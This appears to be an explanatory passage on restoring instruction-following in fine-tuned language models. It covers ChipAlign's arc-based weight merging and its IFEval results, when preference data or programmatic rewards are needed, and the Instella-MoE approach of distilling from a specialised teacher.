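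Deng, Bai and Ren (2024), in *ChipAlign*, merged chip-design models with general chat models. They interpolated along an arc instead of a straight line. Each weight matrix is first scaled to length one, and the merged matrix is then

W = [sin(λΘ) / sin Θ] · W_chip + [sin((1 − λ)Θ) / sin Θ] · W_chat,

where Θ is the angle between the two matrices and λ is the chip model's share. Finally, the method restores the original scale. The arc keeps the merged matrix from shrinking. Halfway between two matrices at right angles, a plain average has only 71% of their length. When the angle is small, as it probably is after light fine-tuning, the formula is almost the same as a plain weighted average.

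With λ = 0.6, merging gave these strict prompt-level IFEval scores.

| Model family | Chat model | Chip model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.5 | 60.0 | 69.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.2 | 27.9 | 54.3 |

Only the 8B result shows merging restore an ability that was lost in fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues had fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct with a low-rank adapter on about 2,000 questions about a chip-design tool, and merging recovered all 7.5 points the model had lost. The merged model's answers about the tool also matched the reference answers better than the fine-tuned model's had before merging.

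The 70B chip model was ChipNeMo, which had started from a base model and so had no earlier instruction training to lose. Merging raised its average across the four IFEval scores by 26.6 points without lowering its score on multiple-choice questions about chips. ChipNeMo's instruction training had used SteerLM, which had evidently not made it good at meeting explicit constraints. The merged model beat both of the models it was made from, perhaps because their instruction training had been complementary.

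Merging the 70B model took 43 minutes on an ordinary processor, so trying it takes little computing power. It requires two models with the same architecture, and it can fail, as it did on the image model that Choi and colleagues tried to repair. The merging ratio also needs testing. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) trains a reasoning model on instructions, merges it with the original, and picks the largest share of the new model that preserves reasoning. To repair a model, a developer could similarly increase the original model's share until scores on the domain task begin to fall.

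### When labels or rewards are still needed

Distillation from the original model and merging both require that model. A company that receives only a fine-tuned model from a supplier may not have it, and an online service may not provide its model's token probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that any open instruction-tuned model could be the teacher, but the failed runs of Li, Zuo and colleagues show that an unsuitable teacher may not improve the model. Preference pairs have an advantage when the original model is unavailable, because any person or model can judge two finished answers. Rewards from a program that checks constraints don't need the original model either.

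The original model also cannot help with an ability it lacks. Vicuna, for example, cannot read images, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does not answer well in Basque.

Even a perfect copy of the original model's behaviour may not be good enough. DPO raised LLaVA-1.5's MT-Bench score above Vicuna's, whereas distillation from Vicuna would have trained it only to match Vicuna. To exceed the original, a developer needs new information about what makes an answer better, from ratings, preference pairs or a program.

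That information can be used to train the teacher instead of the model being repaired. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes training a copy of the DPO model with GRPO on checkable instructions. The copy became much better at following them but worse at mathematics and reasoning. The developers then trained the DPO model by distillation, using the copy as the teacher on instruction-following prompts and the frozen DPO model as the teacher on all others. The resulting model kept most of the gain in instruction following, and its mathematics and coding stayed at the original DPO model's level.
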